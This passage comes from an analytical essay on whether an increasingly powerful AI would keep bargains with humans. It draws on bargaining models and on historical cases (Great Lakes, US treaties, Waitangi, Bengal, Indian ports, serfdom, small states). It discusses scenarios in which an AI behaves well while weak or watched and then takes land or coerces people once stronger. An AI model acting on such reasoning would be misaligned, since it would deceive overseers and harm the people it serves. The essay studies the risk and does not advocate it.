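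The speed of the change matters too. In Powell's version of Fearon's model, if war destroys 20% of the pie the sides divide in each round and both sides are very patient, one side fights if a single jump will raise the other's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. Spreading the rise over many rounds does not remove the danger if humans are very patient and foresee all of it. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will climb from 50% to 95% in steps of five points. Humans do better by fighting at the start, when they can expect 40% of each pie, than by keeping the peace, which gives them at most 24% of each pie once the climb is over. They would lose this reason to fight if the climb were so slow that its later stages mattered little to them today, or if they foresaw only one step at a time. Peace could then last, but the share they could insist on would still fall from 40% to 4%.

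Powell also describes Fearon's result about concessions of territory that shift power between two sides. If each small concession shifts the odds of winning a war only slightly, the two sides never fight. One side keeps making demands, and the other keeps giving in, because giving in leaves it no worse off than fighting would. If AI gained power through many small concessions, the change might therefore be peaceful and still leave people with very little.

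This theory has some historical support. Fearon notes that German leaders in 1914 were willing to risk a general war partly because they feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them more willing to take risks.

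A rising party may be able to reduce the problem by giving up some of its future strength. Fearon points out that European states that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make gains too, so that those rivals had less reason to attack. For similar reasons, Goldstein proposes limits on improvements in AI capabilities. Center on Long-Term Risk's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests that future AIs might also find ways to make their commitments verifiable. But if people can verify only what an AI intends today, the AI may still change its mind when it is stronger.

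### Good conduct by a party that is still growing

Salib and Goldstein suggest that repeated small contracts between humans and AI could build trust. This is reasonable if the balance of power stays roughly the same, because a party that has kept its bargains will probably face similar choices later. It is much less reasonable if one party is growing stronger, because the conditions that led it to keep its bargains may disappear.

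Suppose there are two kingdoms like the one in the first table, one with no scruples and one with a reluctance to break the rules worth 60. At even odds, taking is worth 25 to each of them. Keeping the rules is worth 35 to the first and 95 to the second, so both honour their treaties, and their neighbours cannot tell them apart by their conduct. If their odds rise to 90% and the losses from war fall to 5, taking becomes worth 85, so the first kingdom attacks while the second still honours its treaties.

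If an AI would have lost by breaking the rules all along, its years of good conduct would be weak evidence of what it would do once it was much stronger. The same applies to a company or government that is gaining power through obedient AI. Better evidence comes from cases in which a party kept the rules even though it believed it could gain by breaking them and escape punishment. Such cases are rare while a party is weak, and an AI that suspected a test would expect people to be watching.

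## Three histories in which the stronger party stopped keeping shared rules

Good conduct by a weak party is poor evidence of what it will do once it is strong, so it helps to look at parties that became strong. In North America, New Zealand and Bengal, Europeans or their descendants first dealt with local peoples under rules that both sides used, and later broke or rewrote those rules. In each case it matters what the two sides needed from each other, who could force whom, which of these changed first, how the stronger side stopped keeping the rules, and how long that took.

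### The middle ground of the Great Lakes

In the second half of the seventeenth century, French traders, soldiers and missionaries settled among the Algonquians and other Native peoples around the Great Lakes. In *The Middle Ground*, the historian Richard White (1991) describes the customs the two sides developed there, which lasted in some form until 1815. The French governor, whom the Algonquians called Onontio, gave out goods, settled quarrels among his allies and made gifts to the families of the dead. His allies traded furs and fought beside the French.

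According to White, such an arrangement required a state facing people who lived without one, and a rough balance of power between them. Each side had to need or want something the other had, and neither could raise enough force to make the other obey. In his words, whites "could neither dictate to Indians nor ignore them".

The two sides did not share values or understand each other very well. Each tried to persuade the other by appealing to what it thought were the other's customs. Both often got those customs wrong, but a mistaken appeal could still become a working practice if both sides accepted it. This supports the hopeful view of law in one respect, since people who disagreed about nearly everything kept common rules for generations.

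Whether the rules held depended on what would happen to a side that dropped them. After Britain defeated France in Canada in 1760, the British commander, Jeffery Amherst, saw less reason to court Native allies and cut back the presents. In 1763 a coalition that included the Ottawa leader Pontiac captured most of the smaller British forts in the region, and British officials went back to giving presents and settling disputes. Amherst had underestimated the harm Native nations could still do to the British. Hume's remark about American Indians hints at this kind of mistake.

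White dates the final collapse to when Native peoples lost the power to force whites to accept the arrangement. The peace that ended the War of 1812 left them without a European ally against the United States. Britain had valued Native nations that could fight beside it because they were dangerous to the Americans. Once the two powers stopped fighting, those nations became much less useful to Britain and less dangerous to the Americans.

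Balance and need were probably not enough by themselves. White says that French traders brought many of the same customs west of the Missouri River, but no lasting shared world developed there. The historian James Merrell, whom White discusses, found that go-betweens on the Pennsylvania frontier failed to overcome mistrust. Another critic, Gilles Havard, thinks the French were masters of the Great Lakes all along and used mediation to manipulate their allies. White replies that most forms of mediation came from Native practice, and that French officials found it slow, costly and frustrating.

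Deloria (2006), in *What Is the Middle Ground, Anyway?*, points out that White's concept of a middle ground presumes a rough equality of power, which severely limits where it applies. If equality is part of the definition, a middle ground must end when equality does, so the concept cannot test the claim that shared rules need parity. White's history is still good evidence, because it describes how particular people behaved as the balance of power shifted.

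### Raid or trade

The United States acquired land from Native nations south and west of the Great Lakes partly by buying it and partly by fighting for it. In *Raid or Trade?*, the economists Anderson and McChesney (1994) offered a simple model in which both sides choose between fighting and negotiating according to how much they would lose by each.

Negotiation is easier when everyone knows who owns what. Many eastern nations farmed land that their neighbours recognised as theirs. Plains nations followed bison herds over land whose ownership was harder to establish, which made a sale more difficult, according to The American Conservative's *Raiding and Trading in the American West*.

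The record of treaties and battles roughly fits the model. In each decade from 1790 to 1840, the United States signed far more treaties with Native nations than it fought battles with them. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the army grew during the Civil War, battles increased sharply and treaties stopped, according to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*. A summary from the International Center for Law & Economics puts the end of the more peaceful period at about 1830.

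Anderson and McChesney blame much of the change on the standing army. Before it, settlers who wanted Native land had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. The army shifted the cost of fighting to taxpayers. Regular soldiers also benefited from war, because careers and budgets depended on it.

Suppose a piece of land is worth 100 to whoever holds it. Settlers have a 90% chance of taking it by force, and a war would cost their side 60 and the Native nation 10. If the settlers bear their side's whole cost, they can expect 30 from war, so they do better by buying the land at any price below 70. If the army bears 50 of that 60, the war costs the country as much as before, but the settlers can now expect 80 from it and will pay at most 20 for the land.

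Even then, a sale is possible. The Native nation has a 10% chance of keeping land worth 100 and would spend 10 on the war, so its expected gain from fighting is zero and it should accept a low price. Cheap force therefore explains falling land prices more easily than it explains battles. In *The elasticity of force*, a thesis on the terms of these treaties, Wood (1992) concluded that the government did use its military strength to pay less for land. An explanation of the battles also needs something that prevented a bargain, such as unclear ownership or soldiers who preferred war.

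The timing is a problem for the argument about the army. *Reason* dates the standing army to the Mexican War of the 1840s, and *The American Conservative* dates its rise to after the Civil War. But the country had regular soldiers long before either. Wooster's *Military-Indian Conflict* puts the army at fewer than 4,000 officers and men in 1794, just over 7,000 in 1834 and about 28,000 in 1874. The army's growth after the Civil War fits the rise in battles, but the treaties became harsher well before that growth.

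Native nations' power to retaliate restrained the United States for a time, but it also gave the country a reason to build an army that could remove that power. According to Ablavsky (2014), many supporters of the Constitution used the danger of Indian war to argue for a standing force, and Georgia ratified to get federal help against the Creeks. In 1790 and 1791, coalitions of Miamis, Shawnees and others badly defeated two American columns in the Ohio country. Windisch (2018) argues that the second defeat convinced politicians and citizens that a standing army might save the republic instead of threatening its liberty. In 1794 a new American force broke the coalition's military power at the Battle of Fallen Timbers.

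### Harsher treaties and broken ones

Treaty-making continued alongside war. The Senate ratified 59 treaties with Native nations in the 1860s, a decade full of battles, according to American Indian magazine's *1871*. It is hard to judge restraint from the number of treaties without knowing their terms.

In *US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential*, the political scientist Arthur Spirling (2014) used a computer to compare the language of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and scored them by how harsh their terms were for the tribes. He found that the terms became harsher in the 1820s as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes, as one would expect when a weaker party's outside option gets worse. The scores measure what the treaties required, not whether the United States kept its promises.

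The United States often did not keep its treaties with Native nations, and sometimes it could not make its citizens keep them. George Washington feared a war and ordered the army to evict settlers from land that treaties had guaranteed to Native nations, but more settlers kept coming, according to *Governing the United States and Tribal Rights*. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that sending soldiers against the intruders would be cheaper, as well as more just, than fighting an Indian war on their behalf. His reasoning fit the raid-or-trade model, but the settlers did not bear the cost of war that worried him.

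In the 1830s the federal government sided with the settlers intruding on Cherokee land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but Georgia went on taking Cherokee land and President Andrew Jackson supported removing the Cherokee. Federal negotiators then signed a treaty with a small group of Cherokees who had no authority to act for their nation, and in 1838 soldiers forced most of the others to leave. The government broke its earlier promises and obtained a document that appeared to release it from them.

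In 1851 and 1852, federal agents in California signed 18 treaties in which Native nations gave up most of their land and kept about 8.5 million acres. The Senate refused to ratify them. One of California's senators said that miners would enter the reservations as soon as it was profitable, and that the whole army could not keep them out.

### The end of treaty-making and the return of one treaty

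Congress stopped making treaties with Native nations in 1871, through a clause in a spending bill. The House of Representatives had long disliked being asked to fund treaties that the Senate had approved. Supporters of the change also argued openly that the tribes were no longer powerful enough to warrant treaties. Ely Parker, the Commissioner of Indian Affairs and a Tonawanda Seneca, wrote that each party to a treaty should have "sufficient authority and force to compel a compliance", which he thought tribes no longer had. Representative Aaron Sargent said that treaties might have made sense 80 or 100 years earlier, when great confederated nations stood on the country's borders.

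American Indian magazine suggests that Parker may only have been repeating the official line. Even if he was, the official line was about force. No member of Congress asked any Native nation for its opinion.

The law's immediate effect was smaller than its wording suggests. Congress promised to honour the roughly 368 treaties already ratified, and the government kept making agreements with tribes, which both houses now approved. Spirling found little sign that terms changed after 1871. The law formalised a shift in power that had happened about 50 years earlier.

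Congress later broke the promise to honour old treaties. A treaty of 1867 said that the United States could take more of the Kiowa, Comanche and Apache reservation only if three quarters of the adult men agreed. Congress opened the land to settlers without enough valid signatures, and a Kiowa leader named Lone Wolf sued. In *Lone Wolf v. Hitchcock* (1903), the Supreme Court held that Congress could set aside a treaty with a tribe and that judges had to presume Congress had acted in good faith.

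More than a century later, some older treaties regained some of their force. *McGirt v. Oklahoma* (2020) concerned land in Oklahoma that the United States had promised to the Creek Nation in the 1830s. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the land was still a reservation for purposes of federal criminal law, because Congress had never clearly said otherwise. Oklahoma therefore had no jurisdiction to try Jimcy McGirt, a Seminole citizen, for serious crimes committed there. State courts soon applied the same reasoning to the reservations of the Cherokees, Chickasaws, Choctaws and Seminoles, which together with the Creek reservation cover most of eastern Oklahoma.

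The Creek Nation had not become a military threat in the meantime, and Oklahoma's economy did not depend on the old treaties. The stronger party's own judges applied its rules against one of its states. This is a real but limited exception to the idea that promises to the weak are worthless. Private owners kept their land, the majority accepted that Congress could still end the reservation by saying so, and in 2022 the Court allowed Oklahoma to prosecute non-Indians for crimes against Indians there.

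### Disease, settlers and furs

Epidemics killed a large share of the Native population and left survivors less able to defend themselves, which helps explain why Native nations were weaker than they might have been. But disease does not explain why the rules survived for more than a century and then collapsed. In White's history, epidemics and the wars of the Iroquois had already shattered the communities of the Great Lakes before the middle ground formed.

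Settler numbers fit the timing better. The Virginia Quarterly Review counts 40,000 colonists and 20,000 Native people in southern New England by 1671. For the Illinois country of Abraham Lincoln's youth, it compares about 150,000 settlers with the roughly 300 warriors the Sauk leader Black Hawk could muster. More settlers meant more soldiers, more votes for taking land and more demand for it. Between 1790 and 1871, Native nations were more likely to cede land once neighbouring areas had even a few settlers, however many lived on the land itself. Wooster adds that many Native economies could not supply a long war, so a nation that won battles could still lose the war.

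The decline of the fur and deerskin trades does not match the loss of restraint very closely in either the Southeast or the Great Lakes region. A closer match would suggest that restraint ended because the stronger party needed trade less, rather than because it had gained power. In the Southeast, the deerskin trade had mostly ended by the close of the American Revolution in 1783, some 40 years before the treaties Spirling studied became harsher. Around the Great Lakes, the fur trade outlived the middle ground.

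The decline of the fur trade still mattered because farmers replaced the traders. Fur traders needed Native hunters to stay where they were, but farmers who wanted the hunters' land needed them to leave. In the earlier inequality, the gain from dealing fell as the prize for taking rose. This change could weaken restraint even if each side's chance of winning a war stayed the same. The timing suggests that the change in power mattered more, but power and need changed too closely together to measure how much each contributed.

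### New Zealand

British officials and more than 500 Māori chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi in 1840, when roughly 80,000 Māori lived alongside about 2,000 Europeans. In the English text, the chiefs ceded sovereignty and kept possession of their lands, forests and fisheries. In the Māori text, which nearly all of them signed, they ceded *kāwanatanga* (governorship) and kept *tino rangatiratanga* (full chieftainship). Each side could keep its own reading as long as the other could not impose a different one.

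In the early years, settlers needed Māori more than Māori needed them. Auckland depended on food that Māori grew and shipped to market. A war in the north in 1845 and 1846 ended without a clear winner, so British governors had reason to be careful.

By 1858 settlers outnumbered Māori by about 59,000 to 56,000. They now produced more of their own food and wanted land to farm. Many tribes had meanwhile united behind a Māori king, partly to stop land sales. In 1863 Governor George Grey sent British troops into the Waikato, the centre of the king's support, and the colonial parliament passed the New Zealand Settlements Act, 23 years after the government had promised to respect Māori possession of their land. The act let the government confiscate land in any district where it judged that a considerable number of a tribe had rebelled. The government took about 3 million acres, including the land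 of some Māori who had not fought.

Britain paid for most of the regular soldiers in New Zealand, while the settlers stood to gain the land. Anderson and McChesney blame the same arrangement for raiding in America. The subsidy ended when the last British regiment left in 1870. The colony finished some smaller campaigns on its own, but it did not invade the territory that the king still held in the centre of the North Island. In the 1880s it negotiated for a railway through that territory. The end of the subsidy did not protect everyone. In 1881 about 1,600 armed men occupied Parihaka, a village whose people had peacefully opposed the survey of confiscated land.

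The colony also rewrote the rules through a Native Land Court, which from 1865 turned land that tribes held in common into titles that individual owners could sell. Settlers gained more land this way than through confiscation, mostly by formally valid sales.

The courts then declined to enforce the treaty. A Māori tribe, Ngāti Toa, had given land to the Anglican Church for a school that the church never built, and Wi Parata, a Māori politician, sued to recover it. In *Wi Parata v. Bishop of Wellington* (1877), Chief Justice James Prendergast called the treaty "a simple nullity" as a cession of sovereignty, and held that courts could not enforce Māori customary title against the Crown. The Privy Council in London, then New Zealand's highest court, disagreed in 1901, but the colony's parliament passed laws to limit the ruling's effect.

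The Crown began to accept limits again about a century after *Wi Parata*. Parliament created the Waitangi Tribunal in 1975 to hear complaints that the Crown had broken the treaty, and ten years later let it hear claims going back to 1840. In 1995 the Crown apologised to the Waikato tribes for the invasion and confiscations and agreed to a settlement worth NZ$170 million. The government could have refused without fearing a war, but Māori were citizens who could vote, protest and go to court, and they had won support from other New Zealanders. The settlement was worth only a small fraction of what the tribes had lost, and they received it 132 years after the invasion.

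### Bengal

The English East India Company was a private business that at first needed the Mughal Empire's permission to trade in India. In 1686 it went to war with the empire over the terms of its trade, lost, and had to apologise and pay a fine before it could resume business. In 1717 the emperor let it trade duty-free in Bengal in return for a small yearly payment. The Company also needed the cloth that Bengal's weavers made, and Bengal's rulers and merchants valued the silver it brought.

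By the 1750s the nawab, the governor of Bengal, ruled almost independently of the emperor. Nawab Siraj ud-Daulah accused the Company of abusing its trading privileges and fortifying Calcutta without permission, and he captured the city in 1756. The Company retook it and signed a peace treaty with him early in 1757. A few months later it broke the treaty and defeated him at Plassey with around 3,000 men, most of them Indian. His army was many times larger, but one of its commanders, Mir Jafar, had secretly agreed to hold back his troops in exchange for the throne, and powerful bankers supported the plot.

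Plassey shows the risk of treating either side as a single actor. The Company only had to be stronger than the part of Bengal that would fight. Settler numbers cannot explain the result, because the British in Bengal were a tiny minority.

After Plassey the Company put Mir Jafar on the throne and later replaced him. In 1764 it defeated an alliance that included the emperor, and in 1765 he granted it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal and two neighbouring provinces. The Company promised him 2.6 million rupees a year and stopped paying within a decade. It kept the legal form of a grant from the emperor even though it no longer depended on him as it once had, because the grant still had some value in getting landholders and rival powers to accept its rule.

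The East India Company still needed Bengal's people, who wove the cloth it sold and paid the taxes that now funded it, but it needed their consent less than before. It had once bought cloth largely with silver from Europe. After 1765 it could use Bengal's own taxes instead, and its agents pressed weavers to sell at low prices. The Company kept collecting revenue during the famine of 1769 and 1770, which killed a large part of the population. Its dependence on people's work therefore gave them little protection once it could command that work.

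The British government, a stronger party than the Company, did eventually restrain it. By 1772 the Company was close to bankruptcy and asked the government for a loan. Parliament used the opportunity to pass the Regulating Act of 1773, which created a governor-general and a supreme court in Calcutta. An act of 1784 put the Company's political decisions under a government board, and in 1813 Parliament ended most of the Company's trading monopoly in India. After the Indian rebellion of 1857, the Crown took over the government of India from the Company.

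Parliament had power over the Company because the Company needed its charter, its loans and the help of British forces. This third-party enforcement reduced some of the abuses. But Bengalis had no vote in Parliament, and it put British interests first. Parliament ended the Company's independence without restoring the nawab's authority or giving up the taxes, so the people the Company had conquered came under a new ruler.

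### How much three chosen cases can prove

| | North America | New Zealand | Bengal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the newcomers first needed | Furs, military allies | Food, trade, peace | Permission to trade, cloth |
| What they later took | Land | Land | Taxes, cheaper cloth |
| What changed first | Trade in the Southeast, the military balance in the Great Lakes | Settler numbers and the demand for land | The military balance |
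| Main form of lapse | Rewriting, with open breaches | Open breach, then rewriting | Open breach, then rewriting |
| How long it took | 109 years from Fallen Timbers to *Lone Wolf* | 23 years from the treaty to the confiscations | 8 years from Plassey to the tax grant |
| What later restrained the stronger side | Its own courts | Its own courts and voters | Parliament |

These cases show how a stronger party can stop keeping shared rules. They cannot show how often this happens, because they were chosen for having that outcome. A fair test would first list every relationship in which the balance of power shifted, then count how many of the stronger parties kept the rules. The list would have to include small states that survived beside great powers, and slave societies, whose masters never stopped needing the people they oppressed.

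The three cases are also not fully independent. They all happened within about 150 years, the stronger party in each was Britain or people of British descent, and these parties borrowed from one another. For example, New Zealand judges cited American decisions on Native land. Ideas about race and empire may have caused some of what looks like the effect of power. Historians also know how each case ended, which makes it easy to pick out the moment when the balance of power shifted and call it the cause.

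All the parties were also human, which contributed to both conflict and restraint. Many settlers wanted the same land as the people they displaced, whereas an AI might want nothing that people have, or far more than any settler could use. The conquerors depended on their own soldiers, taxpayers and voters, some of whom objected. When restraint returned, it usually came through such people, or through descendants of the conquered who had become citizens and could vote and sue. An AI that needed no humans would have no human soldiers to refuse its orders or voters to answer to.

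## Trade, slavery and small states: evidence that complicates the claim

In the dispossession cases, power and need shifted so closely together that it is hard to tell which had restrained the stronger side. Other cases come closer to separating the two. Some peoples of unequal strength traded for centuries, some masters depended on people who had no rights, and some strong states held back when they could have taken more.

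Salib and Goldstein suggest that trade may explain why economically interdependent countries are less likely to go to war, and why countries that respect the economic rights of minorities tend to have less internal conflict. India is a good test of the point about minorities.

### Hindus and Muslims in India's old ports

From about the eighth century to the seventeenth, Muslim merchants dominated shipping between India and the Middle East. The pilgrimage to Mecca also included a huge textile market that only Muslims could enter, so Hindus needed Muslim partners to sell cloth there. A Muslim cleric wrote in 1528 that Muslims were less than a tenth of the population in the ports of the Malabar coast, yet the coast's Hindu rulers avoided oppressing them.

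In *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance*, Jha (2013) asked whether this trade had a lasting effect. He counted riots between Hindus and Muslims from 1850 to 1950, long after Europeans had ended Muslim dominance of the sea routes.

| | Number of towns | Towns with any riot | Average riots per town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval ports | 59 | 10% | 0.14 |
| Towns with natural harbours that were not medieval ports | 53 | 17% | 0.93 |
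| All towns that were not medieval ports | 476 | 42% | 1.12 |

The old ports were poorer and more religiously mixed than other towns, and both traits are usually associated with more violence. After adjusting for geography and medieval history, Jha estimates that the ports had about a fifth as many riots as similar towns and were about 25 percentage points less likely to have any.

Muslim merchants might have chosen towns that were already peaceful. Jha checked this by comparing towns that became ports because they had a sheltered inlet with similar towns that had none. The results also suggest that medieval ports were more peaceful, but most are too imprecise to rule out no effect. His other checks are more convincing. Thirteen medieval ports whose harbours later silted up were about as peaceful as the other medieval ports, and being a port in 1907 made no clear difference, so modern shipping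 does not explain the pattern.

Jha thinks trade brings peace only if the stronger group needs something it can neither seize nor copy, and the two groups have a peaceful way to share the gains. A mob could loot a merchant's warehouse but could not steal his contacts in Mecca. Any Muslim could enter the trade, and the competition stopped merchants from charging prices high enough to tempt their neighbours into robbing them. Towns on inland routes, where Hindus could build their own trading networks, were more prone to riots. When two groups compete, violence can even benefit the attackers, because it may drive their competitors away.

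These conditions would be hard for people to meet in trade with AI. An AI could seize land or machines, and it might copy a skill by training on examples of people's work. But the ports are also evidence against the pessimistic claim, because the peace lasted for two centuries after the original need had gone. Jha credits local institutions that developed around the trade. In Surat, for instance, a Muslim community called the Bohras kept to lines of business that Hindus tended to avoid, such as hardware, and paid for clinics that non-Muslims could use. New kinds of need had partly replaced the old one. Something similar could happen with AI if people and AIs built such institutions early and people kept finding new things to offer.

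### Israeli voters with shares to trade

Markets may also encourage peace by teaching people what conflict costs. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2018) tested this on 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters before the March 2015 election. They gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets worth about $50 or $100, which the voters could trade for up to seven weeks. The rest received none.

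The assets reduced the vote for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, by 4 to 5 percentage points from 36%, and raised the vote for left-wing parties by 4 to 6 points from 25%. People who no longer held any assets on election day changed their votes at least as much as those who did, so they were not just protecting their own money. They seem to have become more aware of the economic risks of conflict. The effect on their voting intentions was still present a year later.

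This is good evidence about votes, but the experiment did not measure violence. Jha and Shayo also cite a RAND Corporation estimate that a two-state solution would be worth $123 billion to Israelis and $50 billion to Palestinians over ten years, yet the two sides had still not agreed on one. An AI that could already calculate the costs of conflict would learn little from owning shares, though the leaders of a company or government that controlled an AI might learn more.

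### Trade and war between states

Studies of trade between countries give more mixed results. The political scientists John Oneal and Bruce Russett compared pairs of states in each year from 1950 to 1985. They measured each pair's trade with each other as a share of each state's economy and used the lower figure, because they reasoned that the less dependent state is freer to start a fight. In their 1997 article, pairs with more trade had fewer militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to war.

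Katherine Barbieri found nearly the opposite for 1870 to 1938, when pairs of countries closely linked by trade were more likely to have disputes. She studied a different period and measured trade with a partner as a share of a country's total trade, not as a share of its economy, so both findings could be right. Barbieri and Gerald Schneider reviewed the field in 1999 and concluded that the evidence did not support a general rule that trade brings peace.

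Countries trade less when they expect to fight, which makes it hard to tell whether trade prevents conflict. A 2004 study by Omar Keshk, Brian Pollins and Rafael Reuveny allowed for this and found that conflict reduced trade, but not the reverse. Håvard Hegre, Oneal and Russett changed the model in 2010 and found that trade did reduce conflict.

In 2008, Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig offered a partial explanation for the mixed results. Using conflicts from 1950 to 2000, they found that two countries were less likely to fight if they traded a lot with each other, but more likely if they traded a lot with other countries. A country with many trading partners loses little if it stops trading with one of them. An AI that dealt with millions of people could likewise cheat any one of them and lose little, unless the others stopped dealing with it or a court penalized it.

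### Masters who needed their slaves

Trade discourages violence only if violence would end the gains. Slaveholders in the Americas depended on the work of enslaved people and used violence to get it.

Some Africans in Jamaica won treaties through military power. Communities of escaped slaves and their descendants, known as Maroons, fought the British from the mountains until the colony made peace with them in 1739 and 1740. The treaties recognized their freedom and their right to land, and the Maroons agreed to return future runaways. The planters signed treaties only with the Maroons, even though they needed the people on their plantations much more.

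Needing people can even be the motive for taking away their freedom. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, explained Russian serfdom this way. From the late fifteenth century, the Russian state gave land to its soldiers and expected them to live off the peasants who farmed it. But land was plentiful, so peasants who disliked their terms could leave, and landowners had to compete for them. The state gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs. Domar's general rule is that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but not all three.

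An owner may keep slaves even when free workers would produce more. Suppose a free worker produces 100 and costs 60 in wages, while a slave produces 80 and costs 25 to keep alive. Using the slave lowers the country's output by 20 but raises the owner's profit from 40 to 55. Trade with free people may create more wealth, as Salib and Goldstein stress, but whoever has the power to decide may still profit more from slavery.

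Domar also argues that owning people becomes pointless when workers are so plentiful that wages fall to bare subsistence. The workers are then free "provided they stay poor". An AI that had no use for human work would have no reason to enslave anyone. But people also could not bargain by withholding their work, and the AI might still want their land.

Domar could not explain why serfdom failed to return to England after the Black Death made workers scarce. He suggested that landowners were divided, with those who had lost the most peasants wanting to attract workers from other estates and those who had lost the fewest wanting to keep theirs. In Russia, too, the magnates had favoured free movement because they could outbid smaller landowners. The peasants lost these allies when Ivan the Terrible and then civil war broke the magnates' power.

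### What workers can get by refusing

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, give a more general answer that depends on the worker's outside option. In their model, an employer can pay for "guns", meaning anything that makes refusal more costly, such as guards, confiscated identity papers or courts that favour the employer. If a serf could earn 10 in a town but the lord can make escape cost him 6, leaving is worth only 4 to him, so he will accept any treatment worth at least that much.

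A better outside option forces the employer to offer the worker more, and also gives the employer less reason to pay for coercion. The second effect arises because employers reward workers when the work succeeds, and coercion lets them pay smaller rewards. When a worker has good alternatives, the employer settles for less effort, so the work succeeds less often and coercion saves less on rewards. Conversely, suppose the town wage falls from 10 to 8 and the lord responds by raising the cost of escape from 6 to 7. If the serf refuses to work for the lord, he now gets 1 instead of 4, a loss of 3 when the wage fell by only 2.

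A shortage of workers encourages coercion by making each worker's output more valuable, but discourages it by raising wages elsewhere, so coercion can rise or fall. Acemoglu and Wolitzky think workers' better alternatives probably mattered more in western Europe after the Black Death. In the east, towns were few and weak, and western demand for farm goods made forced labour more profitable.

In *Was Domar Right?*, Klein and Ogilvie (2017) tested Domar's theory on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia, using a 1757 tax register. Villages with more land per worker owed their landlords more forced labour, although the effect was not huge. All the villages were under the same crown and much the same laws, so differences between national governments cannot explain the result. The crown had also forbidden landlords to compete for serfs by asking less of them.

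If AI still needed human work, its treatment of people would therefore depend on whether they could refuse to work. Rival AIs that bid for workers would give people an alternative, much as the Russian magnates once did. AIs that agreed not to compete, or that controlled the supply of food and power, would have both the motive and the means to coerce people. People might be safer in jobs that require skills specific to one employer. Acemoglu and Wolitzky expect less coercion in such jobs because coerced workers have little reason to learn those skills.

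### Small states after 1945

Many small states have survived since 1945 beside neighbours that could easily have defeated them. In *State Death* (2007), the political scientist Tanisha Fazal found that roughly a quarter of the 200 or so states that existed at some point after 1816 died violently, but hardly any did so after the Second World War. In 2001, Mark Zacher reported that territory changed hands in about 80% of territorial wars between 1648 and 1945, but in only about 30% of those between 1946 and 2000.

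Zacher and Fazal both attribute the decline in conquest partly to a norm against it. But nuclear weapons, American alliances and the declining economic value of land may also have discouraged conquest. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition led by the United States drove it out within seven months. This was enforcement by third parties, who wanted to protect oil supplies as well as uphold the norm.

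The norm against conquest leaves strong states other ways to get what they want. Fazal argues that they now replace governments they dislike instead of annexing the countries. In 2020 Dan Altman found that attempts to conquer whole states had become rare, but states still seized small pieces of territory, often hoping the victim would not fight over them.

Recent evidence is worse for the norm. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and claimed four more regions that September. In the United Nations General Assembly, 143 states voted to condemn those annexations and only five voted against. But in February 2025 the United States joined Russia in opposing a resolution that condemned the invasion. In January 2026 American forces seized Venezuela's president in Caracas, which fits Fazal's argument, since the United States did not annex the country. The votes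 alone would not have saved Ukraine, which kept its independence through the first years of the war because it fought back and other states armed it.

Powerful states have selfish reasons to protect weak ones, because they do not want a rival to grow stronger and they want their own borders respected. Powerful AIs might stop another AI from seizing human property for the same reasons. However, these reasons are much weaker if the strong divide the gains. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves.

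### Britain and the slave trade

Rivalry cannot explain why Britain spent 60 years trying to end the Atlantic slave trade. Shortly before Parliament banned the trade in 1807, British ships carried about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and British colonies produced more than half of the world's sugar. Kaufmann and Pape, in *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999), estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign and that it cost an average of 1.8% of national income a year.

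The money figure is less certain than it looks. Naval, legal and diplomatic work cost only 0.05% of national income a year, and compensation to slave owners cost 0.09%. Most of the rest is an estimate of the trade that Britain gave up. Still, Britain clearly paid a lot to help people who had little power to reward or punish it. Enslaved people did have some power. A large slave revolt in Jamaica in 1831 and 1832 made slavery look more dangerous to keep, and Parliament voted in 1833 to abolish it in most of the empire.

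Kaufmann and Pape attribute Britain's campaign against the slave trade to conviction and party politics. Its core supporters were Protestants outside the Church of England, who thought that God would punish the country for slavery and other corruption. They were mainly trying to reform England. They were never a majority, but the main parties were often so evenly matched that one of them needed their support.

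Conviction also helped keep the campaign going. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) describes research by the economic historians Yi Jie Gwee and Hui Ren Tan, who found that ideology best explained how members of Parliament voted on ending the naval patrols. At their peak, the patrols used more than 14% of the fleet. They freed about 150,000 people but reduced the trade only modestly until Brazil, its largest remaining market, banned it in 1850, partly under British pressure.

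Britain opposed the slave trade on principle, but it still took other countries' power into account. In 1845 it suspended an agreement that let its navy search French ships, because the French public objected. That same year it authorized the navy to search Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent. According to New Left Review, Britain bullied Spain and Brazil into search treaties, and many of the people its navy handed over to those countries' authorities ended up little better off than slaves. Boston Review emphasizes the achievements of the treaties and the courts that enforced them. But the law of the sea also protected slave traders, who could escape a search by flying the flag of a country that had not agreed to searches.

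AIs could have moral convictions too, whether or not their developers intended them. The British case suggests that a minority of AIs that cared about people might protect them if the other AIs were closely divided and needed its support. This would be less likely if the most powerful AIs were all copies of one system, since they might have nothing to disagree about.

### Victors who tie their own hands

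A strong state may also limit itself out of prudence. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist G. John Ikenberry argued that the winners of major wars know that their lead will not last and that ruling by force drains their resources. A winner that submits to shared institutions eases weaker states' fears of being dominated or abandoned, which gives those states a reason to join an order that will still favour the winner after its power declines. His leading example is the United States after 1945.

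The United States accepted the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice in 1946, with reservations. In 1984 Nicaragua sued it there for mining Nicaraguan harbours and supporting the Contras, a rebel army. After the court decided it could hear the case, the United States stopped taking part and later withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In June 1986 the court ruled that the United States had broken international law and owed reparations. The United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it never paid. A new Nicaraguan government, which had better relations with Washington, dropped the claim in 1991.

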